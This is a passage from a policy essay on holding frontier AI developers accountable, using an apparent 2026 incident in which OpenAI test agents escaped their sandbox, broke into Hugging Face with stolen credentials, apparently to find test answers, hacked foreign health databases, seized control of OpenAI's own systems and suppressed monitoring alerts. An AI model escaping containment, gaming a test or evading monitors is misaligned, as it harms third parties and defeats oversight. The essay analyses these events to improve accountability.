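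Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. If it had stopped and every rival had gone on, the world would have lost a fairly careful developer and gained little time. The new policy also committed Anthropic to regular risk reports, which gave METR something to review. But a company that profits from continuing is a poor judge of whether stopping would help, and nobody outside Anthropic had the power to overrule its judgment.

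OpenAI's experience suggests that short pauses harm developers less than this argument implies. It paused training again in September, after another agent escaped, and said it did so "at a real competitive cost". Yet it was short of computing power for its customers that same month. But OpenAI released Astra between the August and September pauses, so neither pause shows what a developer would lose by holding back a finished model for a year.

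### Limits agreed between rivals

If no developer wants to stop alone, they could agree to stop together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation with a standard example from game theory. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause. In each pair of numbers, the first shows how well A does and the second shows how well B does.

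| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each do better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. A promise to pause does not help, because each gains by breaking it. A penalty larger than 1 for continuing would make pausing the better choice, whatever the other did.

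Anthropic has described its preferences differently. In the June essay that Felstead discusses, it said it expected to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. If both developers have these preferences, continuing while the other pauses is worth less to each than pausing together, say 2 instead of 4. Neither then gains by cheating on a joint pause, and each needs only to see that the other has stopped, so outside evaluators might be enough if the developers mean what they say. Otherwise, somebody has to be able to penalise them. Rivals are badly placed to do that, because the obvious way to punish a developer that races ahead is to start racing too, which makes outsiders less safe.

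In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

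Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next, and N is the number of predictions. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one in eight would score 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The quantity inside the brackets is the model's "loss".

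Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to using the measure as a limit. Developers calculate it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan argued that it therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A developer at the limit could keep making its model more capable without crossing it.

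The exchange improved transparency by giving outsiders two sets of figures that developers rarely publish, but neither company has yet committed to a binding limit.

A binding agreement might also be illegal. Felstead explains that American antitrust law generally condemns agreements between competitors to restrict output, even when they have a good reason. A developer that decides on its own to pause runs little risk, but the risk rises if competitors sign a contract. A court might then award triple damages to anyone who lost money because of the agreement. In a 1978 case about engineers, the Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition endangered public safety. The terms on verification and penalties are the most suspect, but without them the agreement would not hold anyone to account.

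Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but objects on political grounds to the industry regulating itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A common limit could preserve the leaders' advantage over smaller rivals. Even if the companies did not intend this, they would be negotiating among themselves about risks that fall largely on other people.

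A statute would deal with both objections. Felstead notes that developers who obey a legal limit are not conspiring, and elected legislators, not chief executives, would choose the limit. In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Felstead had seen no sign in June that such a law was imminent, and the president could still veto one.

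## Who can sanction whom: the full map, tested on one incident

Nineteen kinds of forum can make demands of a frontier developer. Most can do only part of what accountability requires and need another forum to do the rest. Following Bovens's definition, the second, third and fourth columns of the table below show whether a forum can obtain an account, question and judge it, and impose consequences. A "yes" in the fourth column means the forum has a direct link to the developer. Otherwise, the fifth column names whom it has to persuade.

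| Forum | Can it compel information? | Can it question and judge? | Can it sanction directly? | Whom must it persuade otherwise? | Has it used its power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Yes, including access to models | Yes | Yes: fines, changes to a model, withdrawal | Nobody, though companies can appeal to EU courts | Requests for information since August 2026 |
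| State attorneys general | Yes, by subpoena | Yes | Only by withholding consent, as over OpenAI's charity | A judge | Conditions on OpenAI in 2025; several suits against it in 2026 |
| State offices that receive incident reports | Only the reports the law requires | No | No | The attorney general | Unknown, because the reports are confidential |
| Courts | Yes, in a case before them | Yes | Yes: damages, penalties, orders | Nobody, but someone must bring a case | States' suits against OpenAI pending |
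| Legislatures | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, in hearings | No, but they can change the law | Regulators and prosecutors | Hearings in California, August and October 2026 |
| White House, under the Accord | No | Informally | Not under the Accord | Agencies that buy AI | First deadline on 31 December 2026 |
| Defense Department, as a customer | By contract | Yes | Yes: it can drop or exclude a supplier | Nobody, though courts can overrule it | Excluded Anthropic in March 2026 |
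| Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes | Yes, on what investors are told | Yes | A judge, for some penalties | No public penalty over OpenAI's staff agreements |
| Injured people and other private plaintiffs | Only through a court | Yes | No | A judge | Suits over chatbots; Public Citizen's suit |
| Voters | No | At elections | Only in local ballot measures | Elected officials | Rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local measures |
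| Journalists | No | Yes, in public | Only by harming a reputation | Officials, voters, customers | OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 |
| Campaign groups | Only by suing | Yes, in public | Only by harming a reputation | Attorneys general and judges | Petitions over OpenAI's charity, 2025 |
| Whistleblowers | No, but they may already have it | Yes | No | Attorneys general, the AI Office, the SEC | Complaint to the SEC about OpenAI, 2024 |
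| Invited evaluators | No, the developer grants access | Yes | Only by harming a reputation | Officials and the public | METR's reviews of Anthropic, 2026 |
| Boards and trustees | Yes | Yes | Yes: they can replace directors or executives, or halt a release | Staff and investors, in practice | Dismissal of Sam Altman for five days, 2023 |
| Investors | What securities law requires | Yes | Yes: they can sell or withhold money | Directors and judges | Pressed for Altman's return, 2023 |
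| Customers | No | Yes | Yes: they can leave | Nobody | Deleted ChatGPT after the Pentagon deal, 2026 |
| Employees | Some, from the inside | Yes | Yes: they can resign | Managers | Google's Project Maven, 2018 |
| Rival developers | No | Informally | Hardly | Legislators, to set common limits | Proposed limits, none binding |

The Commission, in the first row, is the strongest outside forum. It can demand documents from a developer, judge whether the answers are good enough, and fine the company without going to court first. But as the last cell shows, it has only asked questions so far.

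In the third row, by contrast, California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports but cannot penalise the developers. Staff who find a report alarming have to take the matter to the attorney general. Journalists cannot use the state's public records law to obtain the reports, because the California Legislature exempted them.

### What developers give the forums

The links also run the other way, because many forums want something from the developers they judge.

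| Forum | What it gets from developers |
|---|---|
| California's state government | Free use of models, training in using them, and OpenAI's promise to stay in the state |
| California legislators | Briefings, and campaign support from developers' staff |
| Defense Department | Models, under contract |
| METR | Access to internal evidence, and free tokens |
| Public First Action | $40 million from Anthropic |
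| Google and Broadcom, as investors in Anthropic | Business as Anthropic's suppliers |

Several of these links were visible at a hearing on 10 August 2026, when two committees of the California Assembly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI and cybersecurity (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). John Lindsay of OpenAI said the company had offered several states, including California, up to $1 million in free use of its models to test their defences. Kyla Guru of Anthropic described a similar programme for state and local governments. California was one of the first two states to join, and its security staff had used Anthropic's models to find 40 vulnerabilities. Jacqui Irwin, who chaired the session, said legislators kept up with the subject partly through briefings from the companies. Another member, Jeff Gonzalez, asked the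 witnesses to "tell me what you need from me".

The exchange is proper, since the state has water systems and emergency lines to protect and the companies know more than anyone else about what their models can do. But the exchange also makes it harder for legislators to notice what they have not been told, because much of their information comes from the companies they are questioning.

Benefiting from a developer does not always make a forum more lenient. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a commitment to remain in California among the concessions that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, had won from OpenAI. He sued the company about a year later. Scott Wiener received hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and still called in September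 for frontier developers to slow down. But Bonta's lawyers do not need OpenAI's software to do their work, and an agency that came to depend on a developer's models for its own security might be more reluctant to act against it.

### How the attack on Hugging Face came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their true ability. Agents running on the models got out of the test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials, among other methods, apparently to find the test answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local's account of an independent report.

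Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, describing more than 17,000 automated actions and comparing them to the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting. OpenAI did not tell the public that the agents were its own until 21 July. According to the state, OpenAI realised that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack.

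Guru told the Assembly members that Anthropic had searched its own test logs because OpenAI had published what happened. Anthropic found intrusions of its own, and Meta disclosed a similar incident at about the same time. Good detection by one victim therefore led to admissions from three developers. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but California's frontier law did not require it to report the attack to anyone.

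OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Lindsay told the hearing that the company had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research because it did not want to mark its own homework. METR and Redwood published their findings in late August. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the damage.

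These limits matter because accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires an account of the actor's own conduct. METR and Redwood could explain in detail what the agents did, and their report seems to have done this well, but they could not say whether people at OpenAI had ignored warnings. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, praised their work but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when.

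### What officials did

The Assembly hearing was the first public questioning, and its timing was partly luck, because the committees had scheduled it before the news broke. Irwin asked the witnesses to keep their answers to about three minutes each. When Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked who should be liable for an attack by a model, both witnesses said they were not policy specialists. Lindsay would not yet classify the incident legally and promised to follow up once OpenAI finished its investigation.

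Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This was horizontal accountability, with one part of the state answering to another, and it showed the members a gap in the law that the developers' testimony had not made clear. Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In October, California lawmakers questioned AI executives again and called for a broader set of safeguards (Leathley 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

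Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI, and Mission Local reports that they got little. The state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August had more leverage, because each could follow a letter with a subpoena.

The European Commission sent its first requests for information that same month, but none of the safety questions Virkkunen listed was about containing a model during testing. The Commission's power over such testing is doubtful, because Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it goes on the market. But Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks that may come from their "development" as well as their use.

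OpenAI said that the models involved in the attack included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released. The exemption would be hard to claim for any model already on sale in Europe. For an unreleased model, the Commission would probably have to argue that the duty in Article 55 covers models still in the laboratory once a company is a provider of advanced models. The opposite reading is also defensible, and until a court chooses between them, the Commission has a reason to prefer easier cases.

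California went furthest. By September Bonta had opened a formal investigation. The subpoena his office served on 30 September covered incidents arising from OpenAI's operations and models in general, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The wider scope mattered because the state's inquiries revealed the more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI had lost control of agents.

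The suit followed on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. A suit can bring out more information than a subpoena alone, since the two sides must exchange evidence under a judge's supervision and the judge can penalise a side that refuses. If OpenAI has been stonewalling, the state's best chance of getting a full account may come early in the case.

### The complaint and the missing statute

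The complaint's caption cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which begins the Unfair Competition Law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets authorised public officials act to end a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, although Bonta is the only official who can sue under that law. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) and a CNBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) describe the same two grounds. The state is seeking penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53.

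SB 53 could still support the suit, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices and California's courts let plaintiffs prove one by showing a breach of almost any other statute. But the state is not using SB 53 as the legal basis of its suit, even though the defendant is a frontier developer that lost control of its models.

One reason is the threshold that Snow described. Another is that SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, while Bonta wants a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models and to take away the profits it made from risky practices. The older laws let him ask for both.

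The state could have tried to use SB 53 differently, because a large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. A campaign group called the Midas Project has accused OpenAI of this twice. OpenAI denied the first accusation, about a coding model released in February, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. In September, the group said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments covering loss of control for its new Astra models, despite committing to do so, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

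The California Attorney General's complaint makes a related charge, that OpenAI did not comply with its own internal policies, but uses it to show that OpenAI's public assurances about testing were misleading. This is probably easier to prove, because the state has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did, and does not have to show that the broken promise concerned a catastrophic risk.

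The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order that made former makers of lead paint pay to remove it from old houses, so the doctrine can reach a company's past marketing and can be expensive. But the lead paint was still on the walls, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over in two and a half days, so the state has to show that the danger is continuing. The complaint therefore describes other incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into foreign government databases of health information and took administrator-level control of some of OpenAI's own systems.

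OpenAI may argue, as the companies that Public Citizen sued probably will, that the legislature already set the rules in SB 53. But excusing a company from reporting an event does not permit the event, just as a tax exemption for a factory does not permit it to pollute.

The penalties might be small by themselves. If the judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the maximum would be

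80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than half of the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. Counting misled customers instead would raise the total.

### Whether a stronger SB 53 would have helped

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits of developers' safety practices and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener, who is hardly neutral about his own bill, believes it would have covered the attack. The audits might have exposed the weakness before July if auditors had checked how OpenAI contained its test agents, but they would probably have missed it if they had checked only the paperwork.

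SB 53's reporting rule is meant to give the state early evidence of danger, but it did not cover an attack by hundreds of agents on another company. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An office that received a report of every minor breach might overlook the serious ones, but excluding an attack like this one is a major drawback of such a narrow rule.

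*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the attack on Hugging Face. It would not cover the agents that took control of OpenAI's own systems, since OpenAI is not a third party to itself, and it might also miss agents that hijack a public website without touching anything confidential. Legislators would do well to accept OpenAI's support for extending the law but write their own definition of the conduct to be monitored.

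### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. The facts partly support this, since Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their models also got into other organisations' systems. Bonta answered at the press conference that new technology does not put anyone above the law. "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple," he said, adding that companies must not test dangerous things without proper safeguards.

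The objection is a weak legal defence, because a driver caught speeding cannot escape the fine by pointing to other speeding cars. The cases also differ. Guru told the Assembly that Anthropic's model had not broken out of its test environment but had internet access because an outside contractor had left the connection open by mistake. The state's case against OpenAI concerns hundreds of agents acting together and warning signs that the company allegedly missed for weeks.

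It is a better objection to the incentives the suit creates. Boone notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, as well as its research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another laboratory might conclude that publishing less is safer. In July, before any suit, KQED similarly observed that developers who had disclosed nothing might still have had incidents.

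The remedy is to impose the same reporting duty on every developer. A company that has to report cannot gain by keeping quiet, and a regulator with everyone's reports can compare them before choosing whom to pursue. So the argument that the problem is industry-wide supports a general rule much more than it supports dropping the case against OpenAI.

### Which entries the incident confirmed and corrected

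The row for state attorneys general held up best. Bonta could demand information and pass judgement, but he had to persuade a judge to impose a sanction. The entry "yes, by subpoena" is generous, though, since according to the state OpenAI answered only in part. The power to demand an account is worth much less if the company can decide how much to disclose and the forum has to sue for more.

The map was also right about legislatures and invited evaluators. Legislators asked questions but penalised nobody, and METR and Redwood saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Customers could have left, but most stayed.

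Two rows need correcting. The table lists the Office of Emergency Services as receiving the reports the law requires, but the law may not require a report when a test goes wrong. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page gives developers a confidential way to submit reports, but OpenAI did not have to submit one in this case. The Commission's row, the strongest in the table, needs a similar qualification because the Commission's powers over conduct before a release are in doubt.

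The table also lacks a row for the victim, Hugging Face. It had no power to compel anyone, but its security logs contained something that OpenAI's monitoring had missed, and it had the clearest right to sue for damages. Lindsay said the two companies had worked well together on the lessons of the attack. In September the chipmaker Nvidia, which sells to AI developers, bought Hugging Face for roughly $13 billion, so the victim now belongs to a company with a commercial interest in good relations with the industry.

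Prosecutors would also struggle to bring charges, because the federal computer crime law generally requires that someone intended the unauthorised access or knew of it. OpenAI's staff told the models to hack, but not to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, Americans would probably call it espionage and expect an indictment.

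If Hugging Face had told nobody, most of these forums would have had nothing to respond to. According to the state, OpenAI did not know it had lost control of the agents. It might have found out later from its own records, but SB 53 would not have required it to tell the state. Anthropic would have had no news from OpenAI to prompt a search of its logs. The Assembly would still have held its hearing, but mostly about criminals using AI, and Bonta would have had no known attack to investigate.

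If Hugging Face had told OpenAI only privately, the outcome would have depended on whether OpenAI chose to publish. There is some evidence that it might not have. In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, and the public learned of it only months later, when Reuters reported it. OpenAI counted more than 80 incidents but had disclosed 27. Outsiders had no way to ask about the other 53 or more until a state with subpoena power began to investigate the one incident that a victim had reported.

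## Evidence that overseers strengthen one another

California could sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face because Hugging Face had noticed the intruders and announced the attack, and because an official who learned of it could issue a subpoena. Researchers have found that the people and institutions that watch governments help one another in similar ways. The best evidence comes from mayors in Brazil and road builders in Indonesian villages, where audits were assigned at random. This evidence concerns the theft of public money, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy, and the analogy is poor in some respects.

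### Which checks on governments mature last

Members of the V-Dem project, which produced the accountability indices, used its expert ratings to trace the order in which checks on a government develop. Their study, which Walsh (2020) summarises in *Political Accountability*, covers 35 indicators for 173 countries from 1900 to at least 2012. Some indicators record what the law provides and others what happens in practice.

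The researchers borrowed their method from biologists who study how parasites and their hosts evolve. For each indicator A, they calculated

dependency score of A = Σ (lowest rating of B when A has reached its top rating),

where the sum runs over the other 34 indicators, B. Suppose that no country's legislature has ever earned the top rating for investigating the executive while the country's elections scored below 3. Clean elections then add 3 to the legislature's score. The researchers ignored the lowest 5% of observations, so that a few odd cases could not decide the result. An indicator with a low score can reach its top rating while most other institutions are still poor.

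By this measure, elections and parties usually come first. Nearly all the indicators of how they work in practice score between 5 and 27. The main exception among the electoral indicators is an election authority free of government interference, which matures late, perhaps because few people notice when a government tampers with it. The independence of high courts, the legislature's willingness to investigate the executive, and investigations by other bodies such as prosecutors and ombudsmen score far higher, at 54, 57 and 62. Most indicators for the media and civil society fall in between.

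Governments most resist forums that can both uncover misconduct and punish it, because these threaten them most. According to Walsh, governments accept a check on their power only when suppressing the demand for it would hurt them more. Clean elections raise that demand because members of parliament who need votes want to show that they have held the government to account, and because more members win seats without owing them to the government. Campaigners can add to the pressure, as in Argentina, where a nonprofit's media campaign led to public hearings for Supreme Court nominees.

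The researchers call their analysis descriptive and make no causal claim. The order held in most regions and both before and after the Cold War, but they did not test whether something else, such as rising wealth, produced it. The scores also depend on how demanding the top rating is for each indicator. Walsh advises that efforts to strengthen other checks are likely to fail without strong elections, which goes further than this evidence allows. No country in the data has taken another route, but that does not prove none could. The study also offers little guidance on what the United States or the European Union should build first, since both already have working elections and courts.

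Mechkova, Bernhard and Lührmann (2019), in *Diagonal Accountability and Development Outcomes*, tested combinations more directly. They followed countries over time and controlled for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide trends. A freer press and a stronger civil society were associated with lower infant mortality, with a difference of about 10 deaths per 1,000 births between the highest and lowest scores after ten years. The three types of accountability also strengthened one another's effects. The press and civil society made more difference in states with at least a medium level of income and administrative capacity, presumably because a government has to be able to respond to criticism. Because the study was observational, other changes that came with openness may explain part of the result.

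Mechkova and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Marcia Grimes that addresses whether campaign groups reduce corruption by themselves or only under certain conditions, such as a free press, competition between parties and a fairly transparent state. Transparency gives a campaign group facts, a free press gives it an audience, and a rival party has a reason to use the facts against the people in power.

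### Auditors, radio stations and prosecutors in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors visited each one for about ten days, checked its accounts and inspected its building works. The government then sent their report to prosecutors and the local council and gave a summary to the media. In São Francisco do Conde, Bahia, auditors found that the town had paid R$5 million for about nine kilometres of road that should have cost about R$1 million. The contractor had paid another firm R$1.8 million to build the road and had given the mayor's family an apartment.

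In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan used the lottery to study the mayoral elections of October 2004. Chance determined which municipalities were audited before the election and which after. The study counted the corrupt acts in each report and compared 373 first-term mayors who could stand again. When the audit came too late for voters to hear of it, about 40% of mayors won re-election, however corrupt they were. When it came before the election, about 53% of mayors with a clean report won, compared with about 20% of those with three corrupt acts.

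The audits made little difference to re-election on average, because they helped honest mayors and hurt corrupt ones. In the researchers' preferred estimate, each additional corrupt act lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points. That estimate leaves out eleven municipalities with more than five corrupt acts and is significant only at the 10% level. Including them reduces the effect to about four points, which could be due to chance.

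The effect of the audits depended heavily on local radio, the main source of local political news in smaller towns. An audit that reported three corrupt acts reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 16.1 points where there was one AM station, but by only 3.7 points where there was none. A clean report raised a mayor's chance by 17 points where there was a station. The lottery did not decide which towns had radio, so radio towns might have differed in other ways. Ferraz and Finan therefore allowed the effect of the audits to vary with literacy, income, inequality and several other characteristics, and radio still made a difference.

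These voters reacted, while those in the Metaketa I experiments mostly did not. One reason is the reach of radio, and another is likely that rival candidates had a strong interest in repeating the findings. In the small town of Viçosa, a challenger publicised the audit report with pamphlets and a large television screen in the town centre, and beat the mayor by 200 votes.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) uses the same lottery to test whether audits reduce later corruption. By 2015 the lottery had reached 1,949 municipalities, some of them more than once. Among municipalities audited in the same round, those that had been audited before had about 8% fewer corrupt acts than those audited for the first time. An audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action, meaning a police operation against corruption or the conviction of a mayor, by about 20%,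 largely in municipalities that had their own judicial district.

News of an audit also affected mayors elsewhere. When auditors visited one more neighbouring municipality, corruption fell by 7.5% in places with an AM station and by 10.4% in places with local television. Avis and colleagues found no such effect where there were no local media. They think mayors learned from their neighbours' audits how likely they were to be audited themselves.

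To separate the effect of elections from that of the law, Avis and colleagues modelled how a mayor weighs the gains from corruption against the risks of prosecution and losing office. They estimate that the threat of legal punishment explains 72% of the fall in corruption. Simpler comparisons also support this conclusion. Brazilian mayors may serve only two consecutive terms, so second-term mayors have less to fear from voters but as much to fear from prosecutors, yet they reacted to audits about as strongly as first-term mayors did. These comparisons are imprecise, however, and Avis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a sizeable electoral effect.

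The two Brazilian studies are compatible. Voters who learned of corruption punished it, but prosecutors probably did more to discourage corruption by the next mayor. The audits did not reduce mismanagement, such as badly kept documents or poorly stored food. Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* looked at municipal officials rather than mayors and found a short-run improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

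### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

Audits are expensive, and residents might monitor a project for free. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) compared the two approaches in 608 villages on Java that were about to build a road with government money. Olken told randomly chosen villages that the state audit agency would certainly audit them, instead of the usual chance of about 4%. In other randomly chosen villages, Olken's team sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms, and a member of the team read out a summary of the replies at the meetings.

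To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and calculated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. The team also surveyed prices and wages to estimate what the road should have cost. Olken counted the difference between that estimate and what the village said it had spent as missing money. Some material is always lost in construction, so he built four short test roads to find out how much.

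In villages outside the audit group, about 28% of the money for the main road items was missing. The threat of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for a visit, so the expectation of an audit seems to have produced the improvement.

The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither they nor the comment forms measurably reduced the missing money overall. The invitations did reduce theft from wages, which villagers had a personal reason to check, but not from materials, which made up most of the cost. The comment forms reduced theft only where schools distributed all of them, because village officials could otherwise steer the forms to their supporters.

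Even when an audit was certain, almost 20% of the money was missing. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and irregular tenders, which were too weak to support a prosecution. The audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years, and Olken estimated that the missing share in those villages fell to about 6%. The audit results were read out at a public meeting so that voters would hear them, and Olken suggests that audits and elections "may be complements". This evidence is weaker than the main result because Olken did not choose the election dates at random.

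### How the parts combine

The same four steps recur in these studies:

1. Someone finds out what the actor did.
2. Someone passes the facts to a person or body that can punish it.
3. That person or body does so.
4. The actor expects all this and behaves differently beforehand.

The fourth step prevents harm. *Understanding Accountability in Democratic Governance* (Papadopoulos, 2023) relates it to the "law of anticipated reactions", a phrase the political scientist Carl Friedrich used in 1937. Representatives who expect voters to judge them adjust their conduct in advance.

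A little arithmetic explains why a missing partner matters so much. Let *f* be the chance that someone finds the misconduct, *s* the chance that the finding then reaches a body that can punish it, and *p* the chance that this body does punish it. Then

chance of punishment = *f* × *s* × *p*.

If *f* and *s* are both 0.9 but *p* is only 0.1, the chance of punishment is about 8%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 9%, whereas raising *p* to 0.5 would bring it to about 40%. Improving the weakest step usually helps most, and if any step has no chance of happening, the chance of punishment is zero however likely the other steps are.

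Actors respond to their beliefs about these chances, which explains why Brazilian mayors reacted to audits of their neighbours. But better information does not always increase fear. In a model-based simulation by Avis and colleagues, letting every mayor learn of neighbouring audits reduced corruption only modestly, because some mayors concluded that audits were rarer than they had thought.

### What carries over to AI developers

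The sequence of steps should apply to any organisation that can foresee being caught, and a company with a legal department can do so better than most village heads. This does not establish how well each step works.

| Step | A Brazilian mayor | A frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | Federal auditors arrive by lottery and see the accounts | Victims, staff and invited evaluators; the European AI Office can demand documents |
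| Passing them on | Prosecutors receive every report; radio stations and rival candidates spread the news | The press worldwide; evaluators publish what the company does not redact |
| Punishing | Voters, and judges who can bar a mayor from office for at least five years | Judges, the European Commission and customers |
| Expecting it | Mayors hear of audits and arrests nearby | Developers follow one another's lawsuits, but few cases have ended |

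The main difference between a mayor and an AI developer is that a mayor answers to one electorate. The people who hear the news can vote the mayor out, as American newspaper readers can vote out a member of Congress, but few of a developer's critics have any formal power over it. Radio's effect in Brazil is therefore weak evidence that more press coverage would discipline OpenAI. The evidence about prosecutors applies better to developers, because courts can also act against companies.

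A second difference is that Brazilian auditors had a clear standard. They knew that a town needed a minimum number of bids for a contract and a receipt for each purchase. No comparable rules exist for testing a dangerous model. California lets each large developer write its own safety framework, and the White House Accord's minimum standards are still to come. METR could call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but it couldn't show that Anthropic had missed an agreed threshold, because there was none. An auditor without a standard can report worrying facts but will struggle to prove a violation, as Olken's auditors did even with rules about receipts.

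A dishonest mayor also knows about the theft, whereas OpenAI, according to California's lawyers, did not know that its agents had got out until Hugging Face told it. That resembles mismanagement, which the Brazilian audits did not reduce, more than corruption. The audit result does not show that penalties would do little to prevent careless testing. Avis and colleagues found no sign that mismanagement led to legal action in Brazil, so mayors had little reason to fear being caught at it. Developers might well respond if they faced real penalties for poor containment. The evidence is stronger for deterring deliberate acts, such as hiding an incident or misleading a regulator.

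There are also too few frontier developers for a randomized comparison. Brazil has about 5,500 municipalities, so choosing by lottery which ones to audit could produce similar audited and unaudited groups. That isn't possible with a handful of companies, so any claim about what would restrain them will have to rest partly on analogy.

### Where a missing partner would help most

Developers already get plenty of publicity. Their overseers more often lack an independent way to establish the facts, or a way to get those facts to someone who can punish the developer. Three links between overseers stand out.

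The strongest case is for connecting outside evaluators to public authorities. Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence out of the published assessment and refused to give a British parliamentary committee the full version. In Brazil, by contrast, prosecutors automatically received each audit report, and legal action followed more often. A law could require evaluators to give their complete findings, in confidence, to an attorney general or the AI Office. Keeping the findings confidential would address Anthropic's objection that rivals might learn from the details.

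The drawback is that a developer might then admit fewer evaluators or show them less, so the rule would work only if evaluation were compulsory. The standards due in January could test a weaker version by specifying who receives the reports of the accord's outside auditors.

California's incident reports need to be paired with another kind of oversight, because developers write the reports themselves and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a model or a test log. In Indonesia, the threat of an outside audit reduced theft, while inviting villagers to question the officials' own accounts mostly did not. The state could send inspectors to examine a random sample of each large developer's test runs and compare them with what the company had reported. Sampling test runs instead of companies would let a small team cover several developers, and no developer would know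 in advance which logs the inspectors would open. Staff who can interpret those logs would be hard to hire at public salaries.

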